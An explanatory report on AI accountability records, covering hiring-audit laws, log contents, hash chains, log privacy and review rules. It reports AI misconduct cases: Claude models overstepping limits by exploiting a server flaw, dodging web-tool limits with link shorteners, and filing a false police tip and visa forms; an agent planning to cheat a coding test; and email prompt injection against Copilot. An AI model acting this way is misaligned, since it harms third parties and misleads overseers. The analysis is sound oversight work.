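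California's four-year retention requirement would help the rejected applicant more than the EU's six-month minimum, because her data would still exist when she learned of the problem. The California regulations don't require employers to test their software for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, which gives employers some reason to run tests and keep the results.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern disasters more than individual decisions. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety framework at least once a year, but the framework is a policy document, and developers can review it without reading any logs.

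Colorado's legislature passed a broader act in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk AI to write impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The replacement dropped the impact assessments but kept a duty to retain records. South Korea's act is in force, but the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

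### New York City's search for published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for researchers to study compliance. It bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and disclose their use of the tool to candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

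The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Each group gets an impact ratio:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group**

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

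*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as if they were applying for jobs. They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

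These figures don't prove mass disobedience, because an employer without an audit may not need one. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law.

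The missing figure is the number of employers that the law covers:

**compliance rate = covered employers with a published audit ÷ all covered employers**

If the law covered 10% of the 391 employers, or about 39, including all 18 that published audits, the compliance rate would be 46%. If it covered half of the 391, again including those 18, the rate would be 9%. Nobody outside the companies knows which rate is closer to the truth.

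The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might also have been waiting for an auditor, kept an unfavourable result private, posted the report where the students couldn't find it, or sent notices to candidates directly. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law, so the law changed its conduct without producing an audit.

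The published audits may also show better results than is typical. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

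An employer could rationally withhold a bad audit result. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. When companies must publish results that could be used against them, they are likely to publish mainly favourable ones unless someone checks for what is missing.

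More audits appeared later, and Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected all 116 they knew to be public by early November 2024. They had great difficulty finding the audits and extracting the data. Neither study could show whether hiring had become fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that the law's design makes this impossible to determine, because researchers can't identify the employers that use the tools or follow their results over time.

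### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied mostly on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to complain. Those who tried may not have got through, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

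DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That is weak reassurance, because few complaints could reach it and it had found little in the audits it reviewed. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to track complaints and monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

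Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities.

The EU's rules should avoid part of New York's problem. If a provider decides that its system isn't high-risk, even though the system is intended for a listed use such as hiring, the provider must register that decision in an EU database, most of which will be public. Regulators will have a list of claimed exemptions to check. But private employers don't have to register the systems they use, so the database won't show which companies use a particular hiring program. Applicants will depend on the employer to tell them, as Article 26 requires.

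## What must an AI log contain to answer an investigator's questions?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most providers to decide which events to log. They can start from the questions an investigator would ask after something went wrong: which version of the system acted, what input and instructions it had, which tools and permissions it could use, who could have stopped it, and what happened next. Software can easily record most of the answers. It is harder to show that a reviewer had a real chance to change the result, or that the log is complete. A log detailed enough to settle such questions also holds a lot of private information.

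### Who holds the evidence

In the previous section's example, a retailer's hiring program rejected a woman's application in January. A software company sells the program, which it built on a model that an AI developer hosts on its own servers. The woman complained in September, and a regulator sent an investigator.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the evidence that could explain an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a database. Much of the list also applies to the hiring program.

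| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Program and model versions, settings, list of changes | Software company, AI developer | The developer updates or retires the model |
| On what input and instructions? | Exact text the model received, standing instructions, hiring criteria | Retailer, software company | The text disappears after the request unless someone saves it |
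| With which tools and permissions? | Tool versions, requests, results, errors, access rights | Software company, owners of the tools | New settings overwrite old ones |
| Who could have stopped it? | Reviewer's authority, viewing times, deadline | Retailer | Nobody records it |
| What followed? | Emails, changes of status, appeals | Retailer, email provider | It sits in a system that nobody connects to the log |

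No single company holds all the evidence needed to explain an AI incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can study its own logs and instructions but can't look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. The regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the other two hand over, so its conclusion is the least certain. Whoever is harmed first often has the most trouble getting the evidence that best explains the incident.

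They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The text assembled for the model for each decision is usually lost once the request ends, while the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data can last for years. By September the investigator could still ask the AI developer for the weights, but nobody could recover the text from January unless someone had saved it.

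In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public notices described what happened but left out the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and other details that outsiders would need to explain why the assistant followed the email's instructions.

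### Two entries for the same rejection

The middle column below shows the kind of log entry that would satisfy many managers, and the right-hand column what the investigator would want.

| Question | Bare entry | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Screening tool | Program 3.8.1, dated model version, settings, instructions version 12 |
| What did it receive? | Application 48213 | The exact text sent to the model, the job criteria, and a pass mark of 60 |
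| What could it do? | Nothing | Read applications and propose rejections, but not send them |
| What did it produce? | Score 41, reject | Score 41 and a proposed rejection at 09:12 on 14 January, with the explanation shown to the recruiter |
| Who could stop it? | Confirmed by recruiter-07 | Recruiter-07, who could overturn any rejection that day, opened the full application at 10:31 and confirmed at 10:35; the result stayed open to change until 17:00 on 15 January |
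| What followed? | Rejected | Email sent at 17:02 on 15 January; no later change |

The bare entry shows only that somebody using recruiter-07's account pressed a button. The recruiter may have seen only the score, and may have had no power to overturn it. Suppose the retailer changed a setting on 10 January so that recruiters could no longer overturn scores below 45. The confirmation would look the same, and by September the retailer might have changed the setting back. The log therefore has to record the permissions that applied at the time.

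The investigator can tell from the fuller entry that a person had the application open for four minutes, had authority to change the result, and had more than a day left to do so. The neighbouring entries help the investigator judge whether that person paid attention. If recruiter-07 confirmed 240 rejections in 20 minutes, each took five seconds on average. If the recruiter overturned 30 of the last 500, the review looks much more genuine.

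It also matters which software wrote the confirmation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that tells customers a person approves every external email. Its AI agent logs a user's click approving an email to a press address. The firm's policy also requires a permission from a separate authorisation server, but that server's complete log contains none for this email. The firm's claim is therefore false under its own policy, and the only evidence of approval comes from the agent whose conduct is in question. The retailer could avoid this weakness by having its access-control system, instead of the hiring program, record what each recruiter was allowed to do and did. However, the paper points out that even a formal permission doesn't show what the person who gave it understood.

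### When a log can settle a question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this kind of reasoning into a general test, the evidentiary-adequacy criterion. It covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, in the form "did an event of legal category C stand in relation R to another event?" The test is:

**a log can settle the question only if it records both the legal category C and the relation R**

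The relation might be that one piece of information came from another, that someone had authority over an action, or that a permission was valid when a program used it. Janssen applies the test to four questions, two of which arise in the hiring case.

An investigator may ask whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether somebody had authority at the moment of decision and enough time to use it. A bare log shows that the program acted. The fuller entry also connects the proposed rejection to the recruiter's authority that day and the time the rejection became final.

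The other question is whether protected data left a controlled environment. Suppose the applicant explained a gap in her career by mentioning cancer treatment, and the program sent her text to the AI developer's servers. A bare log might show only that the program sent 6 kB to a numerical address at 09:12. That entry could raise suspicion, but to reach a finding the investigator would need a label showing that the text included health data, which EU law specially protects, and another showing that the address belonged to an outside company.

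The criterion is somewhat loose, because some questions apparently need only one of its two parts, labels and relations. Janssen lists only labels as additions for the second case, and the plan for testing the criterion includes a question that depends on labels but not on relations.

Janssen claims only that the ingredients are necessary. A log could contain both and still be false or incomplete, or its recipients might respond too late. The test is still useful because companies do buy logging software without first writing down the questions it should answer, and the test exposes that mistake early. A sceptic could call the test close to a truism, since nobody can learn a fact from a log that doesn't contain it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that leaving out a single field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the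 system logs. If the hiring program never records when a recruiter opens an application, its log won't show whether recruiters read applications before rejecting them, even if it has ten million entries.

Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would get a bare action log, the second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would get legal labels as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. As of the July 2026 version, Janssen had not yet recruited the panels and had no results to report, so the criterion is so far supported by argument and worked cases.

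It also leaves out whether the program marks women down, which is probably the question the applicant cares about most. Janssen excludes fairness because discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions. The applicant's entry could be perfect and still not show that pattern. The investigator would need comparable entries for many applicants, or a way to test the program.

### Why AI is harder to log than ordinary software

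An investigator who has a payroll program's code and input can usually rerun it and get the same payslip, but rerunning an AI system often gives a different result. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested hiring models seven times on the same 572 CVs with identical instructions. Up to 18% of the shortlist changed with GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because these models gave coarse scores that often tied at the cut-off. Another system in the study gave the same results every time, so a company that needs repeatable decisions may be able to choose one like it.

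Only a saved output can establish what the program produced. If the investigator reruns January's application in September and gets a score of 63 instead of 41, that doesn't show that the 41 was a malfunction or made up. Repeated runs are still informative, because if an applicant passes in 40 runs out of 100, her rejection was partly due to chance.

The log must also contain the exact input. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested models on CVs with the same qualifications but different wording, layout or quality of text extraction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, reversed its decision in 29.6% of pairs. Larger models may be more consistent, but the result is a good reason to save the text that reached the model, including anything garbled in conversion from a PDF, because the applicant's original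 file could lead the investigator to the wrong explanation.

Developers can also change a hosted model without telling customers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. A chatbot's behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok led it to raise a political claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that records only the model's name would not show either kind of change.

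Even with a version number, an investigator has to trust that the developer reported it correctly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a particular output and the model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability, so the retailer probably couldn't buy it today. The retailer could at least require the software company to report every change of model and keep the old version available for a time.

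Responsibility can spread across still more companies when an agent does the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the person who makes a request, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the outside tools they use. If the hiring program asked a sub-agent to check the applicant's degree in a university's database, a wrong answer there might explain the rejection. Four organisations would then each hold part of the evidence, and the investigator could join the parts reliably only if every log carried the same reference number for the task.

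The log should also separate what people asked for from what the agent did. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) treats this distinction as a central question for investigators. The study examined the files left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant. The richest source was its session transcripts, which held conversations, reasoning and tool use in one place. In the hiring case, such a transcript could show whether a recruiter had told the program to exclude people with career gaps or the program had started doing so without being told to.

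Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not give the real basis for the answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The justifications in the models' written reasoning were neutral throughout. These models are now old, and the bias ran in the opposite direction to the one the applicant suspects, but written reasoning could omit a bias in either direction. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that persuasive reasoning can lead people to trust a decision whose real basis was different.

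The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping it. An investigator can treat the reasoning as a lead and test it with an experiment. With the saved input and the same model, they could submit the application under a woman's name and a man's name, several hundred times each, and compare the scores.

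### How a hash chain protects a log

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and a change to even one character produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, computes it roughly like this:

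**hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, the number n, contents of entry n)**

Suppose somebody at the retailer changes the applicant's score from 41 to 61 in entry 5,000. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the person recalculates that hash, it won't match the copy stored in entry 5,001. Deleting entry 5,000 also breaks the chain.

Somebody who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, leaving no breaks in the chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), which proposes a similar chain, says that closing this gap requires storing the latest hash somewhere outside the company's control. If the retailer sent one hash to an outside body every evening, any later change to that day's entries would produce a mismatch.

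A valid hash chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them. It can't show that the program failed to log a rejection or logged something false. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made the agent write false records as it worked. In 14 runs, the agent's software left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified all 28 records as intact.

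Omissions also happen without sabotage. In the same study, SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Across 365 unaltered records from five agents, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader and contained no sign that anything was missing. Nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

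Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and had three people judge each record by majority vote. The readers flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One AI model did somewhat better, flagging 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals.

A second log, written by separate software, did work. It recorded the messages between the agent and its model and the programs the agent ran. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in the strictest test, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered short coding tasks and assumed that whoever ran the second log was honest. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check in this way.

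The retailer may already have a second log in its email server. If the server shows 400 rejection emails in a week and the hiring program's log shows 397 rejections, three emails need explaining. A manager may have rejected three people by hand, or the program may have rejected them without logging it. The possibility of unlogged rejections also makes a claim such as "a recruiter reviews every rejection" harder to prove than to disprove. One unreviewed rejection disproves it, but Zhao and colleagues show that proving it requires evidence that no rejection is missing from the log.

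A second log can't correct a false identity that both systems accept. If recruiters share a password, as staff did at the Florida hospital group, both logs will name recruiter-07 as the reviewer even if someone else reviewed the application.

### Storage is rarely the obstacle

Companies sometimes object that they can't afford to save so much. Suppose the hiring program makes 100,000 decisions a day, far more than most employers need, and each entry takes 20 kB, enough for roughly 3,000 words of text:

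**100,000 × 20 kB = 2 GB a day, and 2 GB × 183 days = 366 GB over six months**

That fits on an ordinary laptop. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the full six months would cost about $7 a month. Keeping everything for the four years that California requires would take about 2.9 TB and cost $58 a month. The second log in the *Hearsay* tests needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, or 2.78 times as much as actually stored. At those ratios, a second log would add about 400 GB to 1 TB to the six-month total.

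Storage becomes expensive for agents that work from images of a screen. If each task left 20 MB of images instead of 20 kB of text, six months of logs would take up 366 TB and cost about $7,300 a month to store. Logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Private conversations in the log

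Privacy is a much stronger objection than cost. To be useful, the retailer's log has to contain the applicant's career history and perhaps her cancer treatment, and similar details about every other applicant. A general chatbot's logs are even more sensitive because people ask chatbots about their marriages, debts and symptoms.

A dispute over ChatGPT brought the conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence to public attention in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people not involved in the case, while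 the publishers argued that deletion could destroy evidence. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Both sides had a point, because a court can't examine what a company has erased, but the users had not agreed to provide evidence. The sample was a reasonable compromise for measuring how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. Sampling would be useless to the rejected applicant, because a sample would almost certainly leave out the one entry their case depends on.

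The most familiar remedy is redaction, removing private details before anyone else sees the log. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, while the companies involved keep complete versions in case an investigator needs them. The complete version matters in a discrimination case because the identifying details may be the evidence. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from the name of a college, so redacting the applicant's college to help protect her identity could also hide the reason for her score.

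Another remedy is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The retailer might adopt a scheme like this one, whose periods are only illustrative:

| Part of the log | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions, scores, review times, permissions | Four years | Compliance staff and regulators |
| Application text, instructions, model's output and reasoning | One year, or until a complaint ends | Named investigators, for a recorded reason |
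| Key linking application numbers to names | One year, or until a complaint ends | One office outside the hiring team |

Under this scheme, the applicant's text would still exist in September, and her complaint would stop its scheduled deletion. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but it doesn't justify keeping everybody's data indefinitely in case somebody sues. AI companies already vary their retention periods. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules.

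In the design that *aiAuthZ* describes, a company can delete the private text without breaking the hash chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of the text rather than the text itself. The investigator could then still confirm that the program rejected application 48213 on 14 January but could no longer test why. The fingerprints can also reveal what was deleted. If a field can hold only "yes" or "no", anyone can compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches, unless the system mixes in a secret value.

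Controlled access limits who can read the text while it exists. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every event by default and lets the company disclose events one at a time. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until one represents the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company reveals that entry and 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each (448 bytes). The retailer could therefore show the investigator the applicant's entry and prove it came from the sealed log without revealing anyone else's application.

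The retailer would also need to record who opens the log. Otherwise a curious manager could search it for a neighbour's medical history, as hospital staff have looked up people they knew.

Some AI developers offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. If the software company has such an agreement, either it or the retailer has to save the exact input and output at the time of each decision, because no other copy will exist by September.

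## How should an AI rule be written so that someone acts on the records?

A rule on AI records is more likely to reduce harm if it specifies who must read them, how soon, and what that person must decide. There is good evidence that acting on records changes behaviour. The evidence for details such as the length of a deadline comes mostly from individual cases and reasoning about incentives.

### What the evidence supports

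The evidence best supports requiring review as well as logging. Hospital staff who snooped mostly stopped after getting a warning email, and restaurant theft fell after managers began receiving weekly reports. Both findings are causal, though each comes from a narrow setting. A vague duty to review is not enough, since hospitals neglected the one in HIPAA.

Randomised studies of workplace inspections support giving inspectors direct access to the evidence and the power to act on it. The case for requiring inspectors to have technical skill is weaker and rests mainly on New York, where the state comptroller's staff found far more potential violations than the city's staff had in the same hiring audits. Inspectors also need the raw records, because a summary can leave out what its author missed or chose to hide.

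The evidence for naming a responsible person is moderate. In the study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, employers that made someone responsible for diversity achieved the broadest gains, but those employers may have been more committed to diversity from the start.

The argument for setting a deadline for responding to a record comes from cases such as Philips's long delay over its foam and the small US companies that reported weak financial controls year after year. No study in the earlier sections compared different deadlines.

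The case for tying each record to a decision is mainly logical, since reading a record can't prevent harm if it doesn't change what anyone does. The case for punishing false or unread records more than formatting faults is about incentives. If the fines are equal, a company will fix the formatting faults first because that is cheaper, though nobody seems to have tested this.

There is some evidence for dropping records that nobody uses, since the benefits of the US pollution-planning laws faded over time.

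### A weak clause rewritten

Suppose a draft law on hiring software and similar systems contains the clause "The provider shall keep logs." A provider could comply by storing a million entries that nobody opens. The table gives a full replacement for the clause. In it, a session means one use of the system, such as assessing one job application. The numbers are proposals and do not come from research.

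| New text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| The provider shall log what it needs to decide whether to suspend the system, correct a decision about a person, or report an incident. It shall state which of these decisions each type of entry serves. | An inspector can challenge both missing entries and useless ones. |
| The provider shall keep each entry for one year, and longer while a complaint or investigation about it is open. | The evidence lasts until people complain, but private data do not pile up indefinitely. |
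| The provider shall screen every session automatically within seven days. People shall read every flagged session within a further seven days. | The deadline runs from the event, so a provider gains nothing by failing to notice it. |
| Each quarter, people shall also read a random sample of the sessions that the screening passed: 3,000 sessions, or 3% of them if that is fewer. | The sample can reveal faults that the software does not recognise. |
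| Each quarter, the provider shall compare the system's results between groups of people and with earlier quarters. | Discrimination and gradual decline rarely show in a single session. |
| The provider shall name an officer with authority to suspend the system. Within three working days of learning of a possible serious fault, the officer shall suspend the affected function, correct the fault, or record why neither is necessary. | One person has to decide, and doing nothing requires a written reason. |
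| Within 15 days of finding a serious fault, the provider shall notify the authority and anyone the fault may have harmed. | People outside the company can protect themselves or appeal. |
| The authority may draw its own samples from the raw logs at any time and insert test cases. It shall use inspectors who can test the system. | The provider cannot choose what the inspector sees. |
| A provider that falsifies logs, or fails to read them or respond, faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider that corrects a formatting fault within 30 days pays nothing. | Providers have more reason to read records than to polish them. |
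| Every three years, the authority shall publish how often each type of entry contributed to a decision. The duty to log a type that contributed to none shall end, unless the authority gives reasons for keeping it. | Unused records disappear, but the authority can keep those that matter only in rare disasters. |

If the deployer holds the logs, the rule has to make the deployer responsible for reading them. Otherwise, the company responsible may be unable to read them.

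### How much reading is enough

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions include no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that figure must fall to 5%, which gives:

**n ≈ 3 ÷ p**

| Fault occurs in | Sessions to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
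| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

A fault that occurs in one session in 10,000 would therefore take one person about six months of full-time reading to find. The number of sessions that must be read barely depends on the total, unless the total is small. A provider with 100 million sessions a year needs to read about as many as a provider with a million, even though the same fault would affect 100 times as many people.

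The proposed sample of 3,000 sessions would probably include a case of any fault that occurs in one session in 1,000. The 3% limit helps smaller providers, since one with 10,000 sessions a quarter would have to read only about 300. Reading 3% of sessions still gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any fault that affected 100 sessions.

These are minimum figures, because a reviewer can see a fault without recognising it. If reviewers recognise only half the faults they see, they need to read twice as many sessions.

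### What automated screening adds

Suppose a system handles a million sessions a month, 100 of which contain a serious fault. Screening software flags 90% of the faulty sessions and 1% of the others, or about 10,090 in total. A reviewer would need about 336 hours to read all the flagged sessions and would see 90 of the faulty ones. A reviewer who spent the same time reading random sessions would expect to see one.

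But the provider can't know that the software catches 90% of faults unless somebody has checked the sessions it passes. Suppose an update introduces a new fault that affects 1,000 sessions a month, and the software never flags it. The flagged sessions would look normal, while a random sample of 3,000 passed sessions would have a 95% chance of including a case. The sample is meant to reveal large blind spots, and it would probably not find any of the ten original faults that the software missed, because they are too rare.

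A provider could also reduce its workload by making the software less sensitive, so the clause lets inspectors insert test cases. If they insert 100 known faults and the software flags 40, they have good evidence that it is not sensitive enough, at least for faults of that kind.

In 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to screen its own records, and the agent missed some relevant ones. In July the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the agent's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering files for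 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious. At two minutes each, people would have needed about 307,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts, or roughly a year's work for 150 people.

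Sampling the transcripts covered by the first search would not have revealed the gap, because that search did not include the missing transcripts. Reviewers therefore have to sample from the complete store of logs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so some of those environments stayed in use too long. If reviewers have to record why they dismissed a warning, an inspector can recheck a sample of their decisions.

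### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that a token or fee was supposed to protect, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

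One of the forms was the false tip submitted through the Philadelphia police website on 18 July. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's test logs recorded what the model had done, and the police website stored the tip. Fortune reports that, according to the website's records, the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but both organisations held evidence of the event for weeks without anyone acting on it.

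Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip its AI model had sent to Philadelphia police, and another nine to tell them. Authorities called the delay "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic would still have met a rule requiring it to report within 15 days of discovery, even though the police heard nothing for 81 days.

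The US government's response has the same weakness. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and called this "not optional". The demand followed news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. A company cannot disclose behaviour it has not noticed, so a reporting rule must also require companies to check for it.

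In August, before it found the false tip, Anthropic acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally only ran automated reviews of sampled transcripts afterwards. It has since added software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. That software might not have stopped the tip, because the task involved live web pages from the start.

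### Invited evaluators and public inspectors

AI companies have begun inviting outsiders to examine their work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

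Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside teams in testing early versions of its models with their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered areas such as deception and offensive cybersecurity.

METR's access to Anthropic goes further, but it differs from inspection by a public authority in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Authority under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Company's agreement | Law |
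| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can | Technical documentation, and logs on a reasoned request |
| Limits on publication | Company can require redactions but cannot veto reports | Authority must protect trade secrets |
| Power to order changes | None | Can require corrections or withdrawal from the market |

Redactions can be extensive even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but the public could not check much of the reasoning. By contrast, the material redacted from METR's *Frontier Risk Report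 (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, was unimportant to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

Outsiders who see internal records can still learn things that the public cannot. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The discovery of the fourth security incident also suggests that preparing files for an outsider can make a company search more carefully.

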